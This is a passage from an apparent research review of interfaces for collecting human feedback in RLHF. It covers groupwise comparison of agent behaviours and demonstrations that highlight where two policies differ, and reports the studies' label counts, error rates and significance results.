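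These tests may overestimate the benefit for human labellers, who make more mistakes on close pairs. Testing the selection rules with people, and recording how often those people judged correctly, would show whether the extra information outweighs the extra mistakes.

### Comparing groups of behaviours

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets people choose what to compare. Its program arranges the agent's behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones close together. The user selects two groups, watches the videos and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. The program also suggests groups to compare.

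Each answer produces several labels. If one group has five behaviours and the other has eight, the program creates eight pairs, enough to include every behaviour at least once. The researchers also tried using all 40 possible pairs, but this often left the agent stuck with a poor policy.

Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one to teach a one-legged robot to hop forward. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface, in varying order. The table shows label counts relative to the pairwise interface, and its last row can be calculated from the two above it.

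| | Pairwise | Groupwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of the final policy | 648 | 1,043 |
| Labels | 100 | 187 |
| Labels that contradict the reward function | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Correct labels | 87 | 167 |

The groupwise interface led to a better policy in seven of the ten cases, but Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant. Nearly all of the increase in correct labels came from the larger number of labels, since the change in error rate alone would have raised the count only from 87 to 89. But eight labels from one decision are probably less informative than eight separate judgements, because a single misjudgement can make all of them wrong.

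The researchers also ran simulations on six tasks, with five runs for each method. They first allowed each simulated user 400 comparisons, however many labels these produced, and then repeated the test with the same number of labels for each user. Rewards in the last column are on a common scale so that they can be averaged across tasks with different reward functions.

| Simulated user compares | Labels in the first test | Mean reward with equal numbers of labels |
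|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 | 0.58 |
| Groups suggested by the program | 1,209 | 0.00 |
| Groups chosen by the user | 690 | 0.92 |

With equal numbers of labels, groups suggested by the program led to worse policies than ordinary pairs did (p = 0.035). Each label was therefore less useful, and this approach did better in the first test because it produced more labels. Groups chosen by the user led to the best policies, although the difference from pairs was not quite significant (p = 0.078).

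Unlike real people, this simulated user knew the true reward of each behaviour, and it chose groups that covered the whole range from bad to good. The human participants were told to follow the program's suggestions two thirds of the time, so the extra labels may explain much of their improvement. They also found the groupwise interface more demanding.

The study provides little evidence about converged policies. After 21 minutes of feedback, the best agent earned more than 2,500, well over twice the groupwise average, so most of the agents still had a lot to learn. The error rates are averaged over the whole session, so they do not show whether grouping helped more at the beginning or the end.

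### Showing people where two policies differ

Near the end of training, two policies may differ in only a few situations. A person who watches them in any other situation will see no difference. *Assessing Policy Updates* reports an experiment with 280 people on this problem.

Participants watched an agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. They knew how many points each ball was worth and how many the agent lost for touching lava. After each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's actions, and the program proposed a new policy that agreed better with their corrections. It chose this policy from a small set that the researchers had already trained to convergence with different reward functions. The participants were therefore comparing converged policies of varying quality.

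The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group was only told that the agent had changed, and the program adopted the new policy automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the policies on the grid where they had given their corrections, another on a random grid, and the third on the grid where the two policies' scores differed most.

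People who saw the grid with the largest difference were the best at choosing the policy with the higher average score over 18 grids. Their advantage was greatest when the new policy was worse. They chose correctly in 72.7 per cent of these cases. People who saw the original grid chose correctly in 42.0 per cent and so accepted most of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse.

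People who saw the original grid were better at judging whether the agent had improved on it. When the new policy was better overall, they were right 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for those who saw the largest difference. People who saw the original grid also felt more strongly that the demonstration had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. A presentation that people find helpful can therefore leave them worse at judging the policy as a whole.

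This is the clearest evidence among these methods that better presentation can make human judgements more accurate, because everyone who watched a demonstration made the same number of decisions and a known scoring function provided the correct answers. People who saw the largest difference chose more accurately and also finished with better agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for those who saw random grids (p = 0.037).

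However, the program found the most revealing grid by using the scoring function, which a system still learning what people want does not have. Such a system could look for situations where the two policies act differently, but some of these differences would not matter to the person. It could also use its current reward model to predict where the scores differ most, but it would miss any difference that the reward model had not learned to value. For example, a reward model that ignores spills would give the system no reason to show anyone the cup-carrying robot at the corner by the counter.
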